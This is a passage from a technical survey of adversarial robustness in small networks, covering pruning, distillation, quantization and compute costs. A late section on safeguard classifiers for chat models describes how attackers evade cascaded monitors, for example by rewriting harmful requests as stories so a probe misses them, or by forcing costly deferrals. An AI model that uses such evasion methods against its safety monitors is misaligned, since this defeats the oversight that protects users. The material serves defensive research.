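The smallest network in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiment, with 2 and 4 filters, gave every digit the same label after adversarial training. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, saw the same failure in a network of the same shape. Its accuracy was 11.35%, the share of ones in the test set. They then pruned a network eight times as wide down to this shape. The pruned network had 97.31% clean accuracy and 92.16% robust accuracy under PGD, slightly better than a network four times as wide trained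 alone. This refutes the impossibility claim for MNIST at this radius, unless a much stronger attack would break the pruned network.

Their method removes filters gradually during adversarial training:

1. Copy the large network's weights. In each layer of the copy, keep only the filters with the largest weights and set the rest to zero.
2. Train the large network against PGD, with an added penalty on the distance between its weights and the copy.
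3. Update the copy and repeat. The unwanted filters shrink towards zero while the others adapt to their absence.
4. Delete the unwanted filters and train the remaining network further.

Ye and colleagues also tried to train the smallest network on its own. They combined seven ways of choosing the starting weights with different optimizers, and ran each combination ten times. Only two combinations ever avoided the collapse, and the resulting networks were much worse than the pruned one. Copying the starting weights from a larger network, as the "lottery ticket" hypothesis about pruning suggests, didn't help either.

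On CIFAR-10, LeNet, a small network with about 62,000 parameters, also collapsed, to 10% accuracy. A LeNet of the same size, pruned from one four times as wide, reached 32.4% accuracy under PGD attack. But a very narrow ResNet-18, with only about 44,000 parameters, trained without collapsing. Whether adversarial training fails therefore depends on the network's architecture as well as its size.

The benefit of pruning was much smaller for these ResNets. The last column shows networks cut from the full-width one:

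| Width | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, trained alone | Robust accuracy, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 84.23% | 34.40% | 37.99% |
| 1/8 | 87.05% | 42.45% | 42.86% |
| 1/4 | 91.93% | 44.99% | 47.19% |
| 1/2 | 93.11% | 47.28% | 48.00% |
| Full | 94.80% | 49.31% | – |

At a sixteenth of the full width, the pruned network was still more than 11 points less robust than the full one. Either networks that narrow can't be much more robust, or this pruning method doesn't find the ones that are.

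### Choosing which weights to remove

Magnitude pruning is the simplest way to remove individual weights. It sets the weights closest to zero in a trained network to exactly zero, then trains the others a little longer. The method relies on small weights mattering little, which may not be true under attack. A small weight on a feature the attacker can't change could be more useful than a large weight on one the attacker can easily erase.

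*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses attacks to choose which weights to keep. After adversarial training, the method freezes the weights and gives each one an importance score, initially proportional to the weight. To remove 90% of the weights, it repeatedly attacks a version of the network that uses only the top-scoring 10%, and adjusts all the scores to lower the loss. A weight outside the top 10% can therefore return if its score rises enough. After 20 passes through the data, the method removes the low-scoring weights and trains the rest against attacks again.

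The table shows clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for VGG-16, an image classifier with 15.3 million parameters. The full network had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack.

| Weights removed | Sparse network trained alone | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7% / 45.6% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 80.5% / 49.5% |
| 95% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 78.9% / 48.7% |
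| 99% | 34.4% / 24.6% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

After HYDRA removed 99% of the weights, its network was 17 points more robust than the sparse network trained alone. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 48.3% for the full network and 44.8% for the one with 95% of its weights removed. This 3.5-point gap was close to the 3.2-point gap under PGD, so PGD, the weaker attack, only slightly understated the robustness lost to pruning.

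Removing the right weights can make a network more robust without further training. Sehwag and colleagues removed half of the weights from an ordinarily trained VGG-16 with 0% robust accuracy and left the rest unchanged. The remaining network had 43.5% robust accuracy under PGD.

Pruning can also raise certified accuracy. A small network trained with interval bounds rose from 45.5% to 47.0% certified accuracy at 2/255 after 90% of its weights were removed. This may be because the bounds loosen less when there are fewer connections, although the pruned network also had more training. Removing 99% of the weights lowered certified accuracy to 39.4%.

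### Where robust accuracy falls faster

In these experiments, losing capacity also hurt robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues trained a small VGG network with 75% of its weights missing from the start. With ordinary training, it kept 92% of the full network's clean accuracy, but with adversarial training at 8/255, it kept only 74% of the full network's robust accuracy. The difference was smaller for larger networks but didn't disappear.

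The ResNets above follow the same pattern. Cutting their width to a sixteenth lowers clean accuracy by 10.6 points after ordinary training and robust accuracy by 14.9 points after adversarial training. This supports Mądry and colleagues' claim about capacity and, unlike their own comparison on CIFAR-10, covers very small networks. However, the comparison reverses when measured by the relative increase in error. The ordinarily trained network's error rate triples, from 5.2% to 15.8%, while the adversarially trained network's error rate under attack rises by less than a third.

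Pruning reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On ImageNet, HYDRA removed 95% of the weights of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Clean accuracy fell by about a fifth, from 60.2% to 47.1%, and robust accuracy at 4/255 fell by about a third, from 32.0% to 21.4%.

### Testing pruned networks with AutoAttack

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that only nine of the original papers had used AutoAttack. They ran the 11 methods with usable code themselves and tested every network with AutoAttack at 8/255. These are some of the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

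| Method | Full network | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | – | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| Magnitude pruning, different share per layer | – | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| RobustBird | – | 43.35% | 44.60% | 37.08% |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |

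HARP removed 99% of the weights, leaving about 112,000, and lost only 4 points of robust accuracy. The ResNet at an eighth of the full width has more parameters, but it reached only 42.45% robust accuracy when Ye and colleagues trained it alone, even against PGD, a weaker attack.

HARP and FlyingBird both optimize how many weights to remove from each layer, and Piras and colleagues think this explains the two methods' success. Letting the share of weights removed differ between layers improved magnitude pruning by up to 7 points. This fits Huang, Wang and colleagues' finding that the last stage of a robust network can be much smaller than usual.

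Early in training, RobustBird finds which connections to keep, then trains the sparse network from its original starting weights. With 95% of the weights removed, it came within about a point of HARP. Knowing which connections to keep may therefore provide most of the benefit at that level, but not with 99% removed, where RobustBird was 8 points worse than HARP.

Removing whole filters usually lowers robust accuracy more. The best filter-pruning method kept 44.30% robust accuracy with 90% of the ResNet-18 removed, while Ye and colleagues' method kept 37.30%.

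Piras and colleagues also compared their AutoAttack results with the PGD results in the original papers. The PGD results were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher, though some of this difference may come from retraining the networks. Comparing a pruned network's PGD score with a large network's AutoAttack score would make pruning look much better than it is. PGD also overstates the robustness of full networks, by 3.6 points for Sehwag and colleagues' VGG-16, so the difference doesn't show that pruned networks are especially good at resisting weak attacks.

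### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation lets the small network have any architecture. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues trained a small student network S to match a large teacher T by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x+\delta),\,T^t(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S^t(x),\,y\big)\right]$$

KL measures how much the two networks' class probabilities differ, and ℓ is the usual loss on the true label. The temperature t divides the scores before the networks convert them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The weight α is usually 1, which removes the second term. The perturbation δ comes from a PGD attack on the student. If the teacher gives a clean horse image probabilities of 70% horse, 20% deer and 10% dog, the student is trained to give the same probabilities for the attacked image.

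The student was MobileNetV2, a 2.3-million-parameter network designed for phones, and the teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 with 46 million parameters. Against a 20-step PGD attack, the distilled student had 50.42% robust accuracy, compared with 46.90% for the same network after ordinary adversarial training and 56.61% for the teacher.

But the teacher doesn't have to be large. A ResNet-18 with only 44.46% robust accuracy trained a MobileNetV2 to 50.22%, almost as good as the one trained by the WideResNet. The same teacher trained another ResNet-18 to 51.21%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the more informative labels rather than the teacher's extra capacity.

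The gain from 44.46% to 51.21% also looks larger than it should, because the first ResNet-18 was poorly trained. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) reports 49.11% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under a similar attack. The same paper introduced RSLAD, which uses the teacher's probabilities instead of the true labels everywhere, including when it creates the attacks. These are the results under AutoAttack, with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher that has 53.08% robust accuracy:

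| Training | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 45.83% | 46.32% |
| TRADES alone | 49.23% | 47.17% |
| Method of Goldblum and colleagues | 49.19% | 48.34% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 50.17% |

The older distillation method was no better than TRADES for ResNet-18, so its advantage depended on what it was compared with. RSLAD beat TRADES by 2.3 points for ResNet-18 and 3.0 for MobileNetV2. RSLAD networks were trained for 300 passes over the data, but the longer training probably explains little of this gain, because extending the older method from 200 to 300 passes added only half a point.

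### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students with much stronger teachers. The last column shows how many of the attacks on the student were also effective against the teacher:

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Attacks that transfer |
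|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |

The most robust teacher, the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, produced a student 8 points worse than the least robust teacher's. A difference in size can't fully explain this, because the smallest teacher in the table produced the worst student.

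Lee and Chung blame the teacher's overconfidence. If an attack on the student has no effect on the teacher, the teacher gives almost all its probability to the correct class. The student then learns from labels as hard as the original ones and overfits. Students of the two worst teachers lost 5 to 7 points of robust accuracy between their peak during training and the end, while students of the other two lost at most 0.2 points. Their remedy, SAAD, gives less weight to training images whose attacks don't transfer to the teacher. They report that it improves AutoAttack accuracy over earlier methods on three datasets.

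More data may help a small network more than a better teacher would. The best student in the table has 52.21% robust accuracy, while the PreActResNet-18 on RobustBench, a network of about the same size, reached 58.50% with 100 million synthetic images and no teacher. The WideResNet-94-16 also trained on synthetic images that its student never saw, so the 30-point gap between teacher and student isn't due to size alone.

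Some training images may be too hard for small networks. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each architecture with six training methods, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong under attack at each network's peak robust accuracy. The count was 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. They conclude that the small networks can't represent the features these images require. They also prove that if a two-layer student network can't use one of two robust features, a teacher network that is confident about images with that feature makes the student memorize noise instead.

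The proof assumes that the student can't use the feature, so it doesn't show that real small networks have this limitation. The counts are better evidence, but they depend strongly on training. WideResNet-28-10 networks consistently failed on 9,744 images when trained with one teacher and on 2,713 with another. The first number is higher than the 8,360 for ResNet-18 networks trained without a teacher. Some of the images that small networks miss may therefore be learnable with a better training method.

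### How much of the gap closes

For each experiment, we can compare the improvement in the small network with the original gap between the small and large networks:

| Method and small network | Small, trained alone | Small, pruned or taught | Large | Share of gap closed | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter pruning, MNIST, 2 and 4 filters | 11.35% | 92.16% | 93.51% | 98% | PGD |
| Filter pruning, ResNet at 1/16 width | 34.40% | 37.99% | 49.31% | 24% | PGD |
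| HYDRA, VGG-16 with 5% of weights | 42.3% | 48.7% | 51.9% | 67% | PGD |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 with 1% of weights | 24.6% | 41.7% | 51.9% | 63% | PGD |
| RSLAD, ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 51.49% | 53.08% | 59% | AutoAttack |
| RSLAD, MobileNetV2 | 47.17% | 50.17% | 53.08% | 51% | AutoAttack |

On CIFAR-10, pruning and distillation often close about half of the gap or more. Filter pruning is less consistent, closing 6% to 51% of it at the four ResNet widths. If the networks trained alone had been given equally good training, these shares would be lower bounds on how much of the gap comes from training, because a better method might find a more robust small network. But the pruned networks usually train for longer in total. HYDRA's make about 220 passes through the data, including the full network's training.

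The remaining gap could come from limited capacity or from methods that still fall short.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits without changing the number of parameters. Going from 32 bits to 8 reduces a network's size in memory by a factor of four.

Rounding can make small input changes larger. Suppose a network rounds each unit's output to the nearest 0.1. If an attacker raises an output from 0.149 to 0.151, the rounded value jumps from 0.1 to 0.2, so a change of 0.002 becomes a change of 0.1. Rounding also erases many changes, such as one from 0.11 to 0.14, but an attacker can look for changes that survive. The effect is worse if earlier layers have already enlarged the change. Lin, Gan and Han's Defensive Quantization (2019) limits this enlargement by keeping the network's Lipschitz constant small, but Goldblum and colleagues point out that the paper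 doesn't test the method against strong attacks.

Ordinary PGD fails in such tests because a rounding function's gradient is zero almost everywhere. It also fails on networks with very large output scores. A suitable attack either calculates the gradient as if there were no rounding or, like Square Attack, uses no gradients.

This problem doesn't arise when only the weights are rounded. Sehwag and colleagues found that storing each weight of HYDRA's networks in 8 bits lowered clean and robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point each, even when 99% of the weights had been removed. But 8 bits still allow 256 different values, so the result is weak evidence for how networks with 4 bits or fewer would perform. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, describes ATMC, a method that combines pruning, quantization and adversarial training. ATMC's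 developers found that compression can preserve robustness if it takes attacks into account, but may reduce it otherwise.

### Growing a network during training

*GRAPE* grows a network during adversarial training instead of shrinking one. It starts with a ResNet-18 whose eight blocks have a quarter of their usual internal width, and widens one block at a time by about 15%. The new channels start with output weights of zero, so adding them doesn't immediately change the network's outputs.

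To choose which block to widen, the method estimates how many independent directions each block's outputs use on attacked images and divides that number by the block's internal width. If two blocks use about 40 directions each, but one has 50 internal channels and the other has 100, their scores are about 0.8 and 0.4. The method widens the first block because it seems to have less spare capacity.

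The table compares the final networks on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. All use almost the same computation to classify an image. "Stabilized" training adds a penalty that smooths the loss, especially around vulnerable images.

| Training | Parameters relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 100% | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Growth only | 75% | 82.82% | 53.28% |
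| Fixed size, stabilized | 100% | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Growth in a fixed order, stabilized | 100% | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| GRAPE (guided growth, stabilized) | 79% | 82.43% | 56.94% |

GRAPE gained 5.2 points over ordinary adversarial training, but stabilization alone accounted for 4.4 of those points. Growth in a fixed order is the best test of whether starting small helps, because it ends with the same architecture as the fixed-size network. It added about half a point, which is weak evidence that the order in which a network gets its capacity matters.

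Guided growth added another 0.4 points of robust accuracy with a fifth fewer parameters. The saving in parameters is more convincing than the gain in accuracy, since such a small difference could come from chance or the attack. *GRAPE* reports no AutoAttack results for these networks. It also doesn't compare them with a larger network, so the experiment can't show how much growth would narrow the gap between small and large networks.

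## Running robust classifiers on limited compute

Pruning and distillation produce a network that takes little compute to run but a lot to make. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who provides the training compute, the memory and the compute for inference (classifying new inputs), because robustness doesn't increase all three requirements equally.

### Three separate costs

Training compute can be measured in forward passes, each of which runs one image through the network once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, since calculating the gradients takes about twice as much work as the forward pass. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 for a step of adversarial training with TRADES, which is nine times as much compute. Each of the ten PGD steps takes two, the attack needs one more for the network's outputs on the clean image, and the remaining six go to the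 loss, which covers both the clean and the attacked image.

Inference takes a single forward pass, exactly as in an ordinary network of the same shape. Robustness therefore makes inference more expensive only if it requires a larger network. Dividing the 7,822 operations in the training rule by 27 gives about 290 per parameter for each image that a WideResNet classifies:

| Network | Weights in memory (32-bit) | Operations per image | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
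|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 146 MB | 10.6 billion | 67.73% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 316 MB | 23 billion | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 1.46 GB | 106 billion | 73.71% |

The last 2.1 points cost 4.6 times as much memory and computation.

Memory and energy are the main limits on a phone, because its networks are trained before they are installed. A vehicle must also classify each camera frame before a deadline, so its longest processing time matters more than its average. A data centre's costs can be spread over many requests, but the total bill grows with the number of users and often includes training.

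Hardware faults are a further problem on small devices. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks are more sensitive than ordinary ones to faults that corrupt their weights.

Some defences work during inference rather than training, for example by cleaning each input before classifying it. They reduce the computation needed for training but add computation and memory for every input, so *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) recommends robust training where fast answers are critical.

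### Training a smaller network for longer

A smaller network can reach the same predicted loss as a larger one if it trains on more images. In the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, the loss is A/N^α + B/D^β + E, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. Suppose N\* and D\* are the best choices for some training budget. If we multiply the size by ω_N and the number of images by ω_D, the loss stays the same when the increase in the first term equals the decrease in the second:

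$$\frac{A}{N_*^{\alpha}}\left(\omega_N^{-\alpha}-1\right)=\frac{B}{D_*^{\beta}}\left(1-\omega_D^{-\beta}\right)$$

At the best choices, 1% more parameters helps as much as 1% more images, so αA/N\*^α = βB/D\*^β. Substituting this and solving for ω_D gives

$$\omega_D=\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(\omega_N^{-\alpha}-1\right)\right)^{-1/\beta}$$

With the published α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, halving the network gives 0.5^(−0.24) = 1.181, so the number of training images must grow by a factor of ω_D = (1 − 0.958 × 0.181)^(−4.35), or about 2.29. Training compute is then 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.14, times the original. Bartoldson and colleagues put the increase at about 10%, slightly less than the 14% their rounded constants give.

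The last column applies the formula to the budget of the 2023 WideResNet-70-16, for which the best network has about 93 million parameters:

| Relative size | Relative number of images | Relative training compute | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 93 million parameters, 287 million images |
| 1/2 | 2.3 | 1.14 | 47 million parameters, 660 million images |
| 1/4 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 23 million parameters, 2.3 billion images |
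| 1/8 | 67 | 8.4 | 12 million parameters, 19 billion images |

Below about 5% of the best size, no amount of data is enough.

Halving the network in this example adds 3 × 10¹⁹ operations to training and saves about 13.5 billion on every image classified afterwards, so it reduces total computation after about 2.2 billion images. One camera taking 30 images per second would need more than two years to produce that many, and a thousand such cameras would need less than a day.

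The formula is least reliable for the small networks people most want to use it for. The fit excludes small networks' runs on large, high-quality datasets. The 79-million-parameter network still performed about as predicted, so a modest reduction in size seems safe. The rows for a quarter and an eighth are extrapolations, and they assume billions of synthetic images as varied as the study's 300 million.

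### The clean accuracy given up

In VanillaBench, published in July 2026, Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust networks lose on average:

| Test | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary network | Loss against the same or a similar architecture | Loss, exact matches only |
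|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The comparison between similar architectures is the fairest, but about half of its matches are approximate, and they change the CIFAR-100 result by 3.5 points. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the system with the smallest loss against the best ordinary network, 4.27 points, combines a robust network with an ordinary one, so someone short of compute would have to run both.

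Bunzel doesn't break the losses down by network size, but earlier experiments suggest that shrinking a large network lowers clean accuracy only slightly at first. WideResNet-82-8 has 93.11% clean accuracy, and the 4.6 times larger WideResNet-94-16 has 93.68%. Very small networks lose much more. The 1-million-parameter network of Huang, Wang and colleagues, trained without synthetic data, makes about 194 mistakes per 1,000 unaltered images, while an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 makes about 40. Most users will rarely meet an attacker, so they would mainly notice these extra mistakes.

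### Screening a language model's traffic

Companies that run chat models use safeguard classifiers to screen prompts and replies for dangerous content. These classifiers face deliberate attacks and must check every conversation, so their developers have published unusually detailed figures on how much compute the classifiers need.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how later versions changed this. Judging each reply together with its prompt made the classifier harder to fool but raised its cost by half. The next version screened all traffic with a small classifier and sent only suspicious conversations to a larger one. The average cost of such a system is

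$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of the traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of using the large one for everything. The measured saving over the previous version was larger, a factor of 5.4, but a factor of 3 came from an updated second-stage classifier and more efficient software.

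The first stage now accounted for 77% of the compute, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of values the chat model has already computed. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In the final system, the first stage passed 5.5% of traffic on to the next, and the whole system used 3.5% as much compute as the first-generation design. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% overhead on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

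The probe relies on the capacity of the large model it reads from, so its results are not evidence that a tiny network can be robust. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large model and got about the same performance as a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. They did not test attacks aimed at the new classifiers. Reusing the large model also saves memory. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a model with a built-in probe needed 6.5 to 7.0 GB, while adding a separate guard model raised this to between 8.0 and 22.8 GB.

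Other companies use similar designs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that a monitor as capable as the chat model could double the cost of running it. They let a probe decide the clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. (The saving is larger than 8% would suggest, presumably because the prompts sent on were shorter than average.)

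OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using small classifiers to select what a larger reasoning model reviews. Safety reasoning still took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. A smaller reasoning model may sometimes be enough. In OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters both scored 82.9% on one moderation test, and the smaller version scored slightly higher on another. But these tests don't measure how well either version resists an attacker.

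### Attacking the choice of model

If a system sends a larger model only the inputs its first stage is unsure about, an attacker can try to make the first stage confident and wrong, so that the larger model never sees the input. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the probe missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. They say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

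An attacker can also target the compute budget by making many inputs look doubtful, so that the larger model has to process them all. *Forced Deferral* (2026) measures this with the reroute rate, the share of inputs that reach the larger model. Training the routing rule against attacks may help, since *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) reports that a rule trained this way kept its performance while earlier ones degraded badly.

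Proofs of robustness for individual image classifiers may not hold when the classifiers are combined. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) proposed running certified networks in sequence and using the answer of the first one that can certify its own. Suppose the first network can't certify its answer for a horse image, but the second certifies "horse". Within the certified radius, there may be an altered image that the first network certifies as "deer". An attacker could use that image to change the system's answer to "deer", even though each network's certificate is correct for that network.

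*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that exploits this weakness. One system's claimed certified accuracy was 97%, but its accuracy under attack was as low as 11%. The combined systems were almost always less robust than their best single network.

### Choosing under a fixed budget

Suppose a device can spend 10.6 billion operations per image, which is enough for WideResNet-28-10. Its designer has four main choices.

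The first is to train that network for longer. The scaling law predicts 67.9% robust accuracy against PGD after 100 million good synthetic images and 69.7% after 300 million, or about a point less under AutoAttack. The longer run would take about 40% of the compute used to train the 2023 network. The existing WideResNet-28-10 reaches 67.73%, which makes the 67.9% prediction credible, but the law may be too optimistic for networks of this size. If tripling the images adds much less than the predicted 1.8 points, the network is probably too small to benefit from the extra images.

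A distilled network needs the same compute at inference as one trained without a teacher. Distillation added 2 to 3 points over TRADES in small networks without synthetic data, and it may add less when such data is plentiful. The designer should compare the student under AutoAttack with an identical network trained without a teacher, using the same images and the same total compute, and use distillation only if the student does better.

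Running a larger network on only some images could in theory do better. WideResNet-28-4, with 6 million parameters, uses about 1.7 billion operations per image, which leaves enough of the budget to send 39% of images to WideResNet-82-8. Robust accuracy could reasonably reach at most about 71.59%, the larger network's own figure. But an image that goes through both networks takes 24.6 billion operations, 2.3 times the budget, and an attacker might force this for every image. The design has failed if an attack on the whole system lowers robust accuracy below that of WideResNet-28-10 alone, or causes more than 39% of images to be sent to the larger network.

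The designer can also protect against a smaller radius. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, a large CIFAR-10 network had 53.4% certified accuracy and 68.7% clean accuracy at 2/255, compared with 16.6% and 19.4% at 8/255. Later methods do much better at both radii, but the smaller one is still far easier. But a smaller radius gives a weaker guarantee, and at 2/255 it doesn't cover attackers who can change pixel values by more than 2 levels out of 255.

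For a phone or a vehicle, longer training is the option best supported by evidence, and distillation is worth adding if it passes its test. Selective use is better suited to a data centre, which can handle a temporary increase in computation. Reducing the perturbation radius makes sense only if something outside the network limits the attacker.

### Who can afford the training

The best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train, or about 940 GPU-hours at the peak speed they assume for a modern GPU. Real training runs more slowly, but a university group could still afford it. The whole study used more than 10²² operations, or at least 6,600 GPU-hours. These figures exclude generating the synthetic images. A typical ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so robust training at a useful resolution quickly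 becomes a job for companies and national laboratories.

Free weights remove the cost of training a classifier, but not the cost of running it. OpenAI, for example, lets anyone download and modify its gpt-oss-safeguard models. Probes take much less compute to run, but they require access to the chat model's internal activations. A company that rents a closed model can't add its own probe and has to pay for a separate classifier, unless the model's developer provides the screening.
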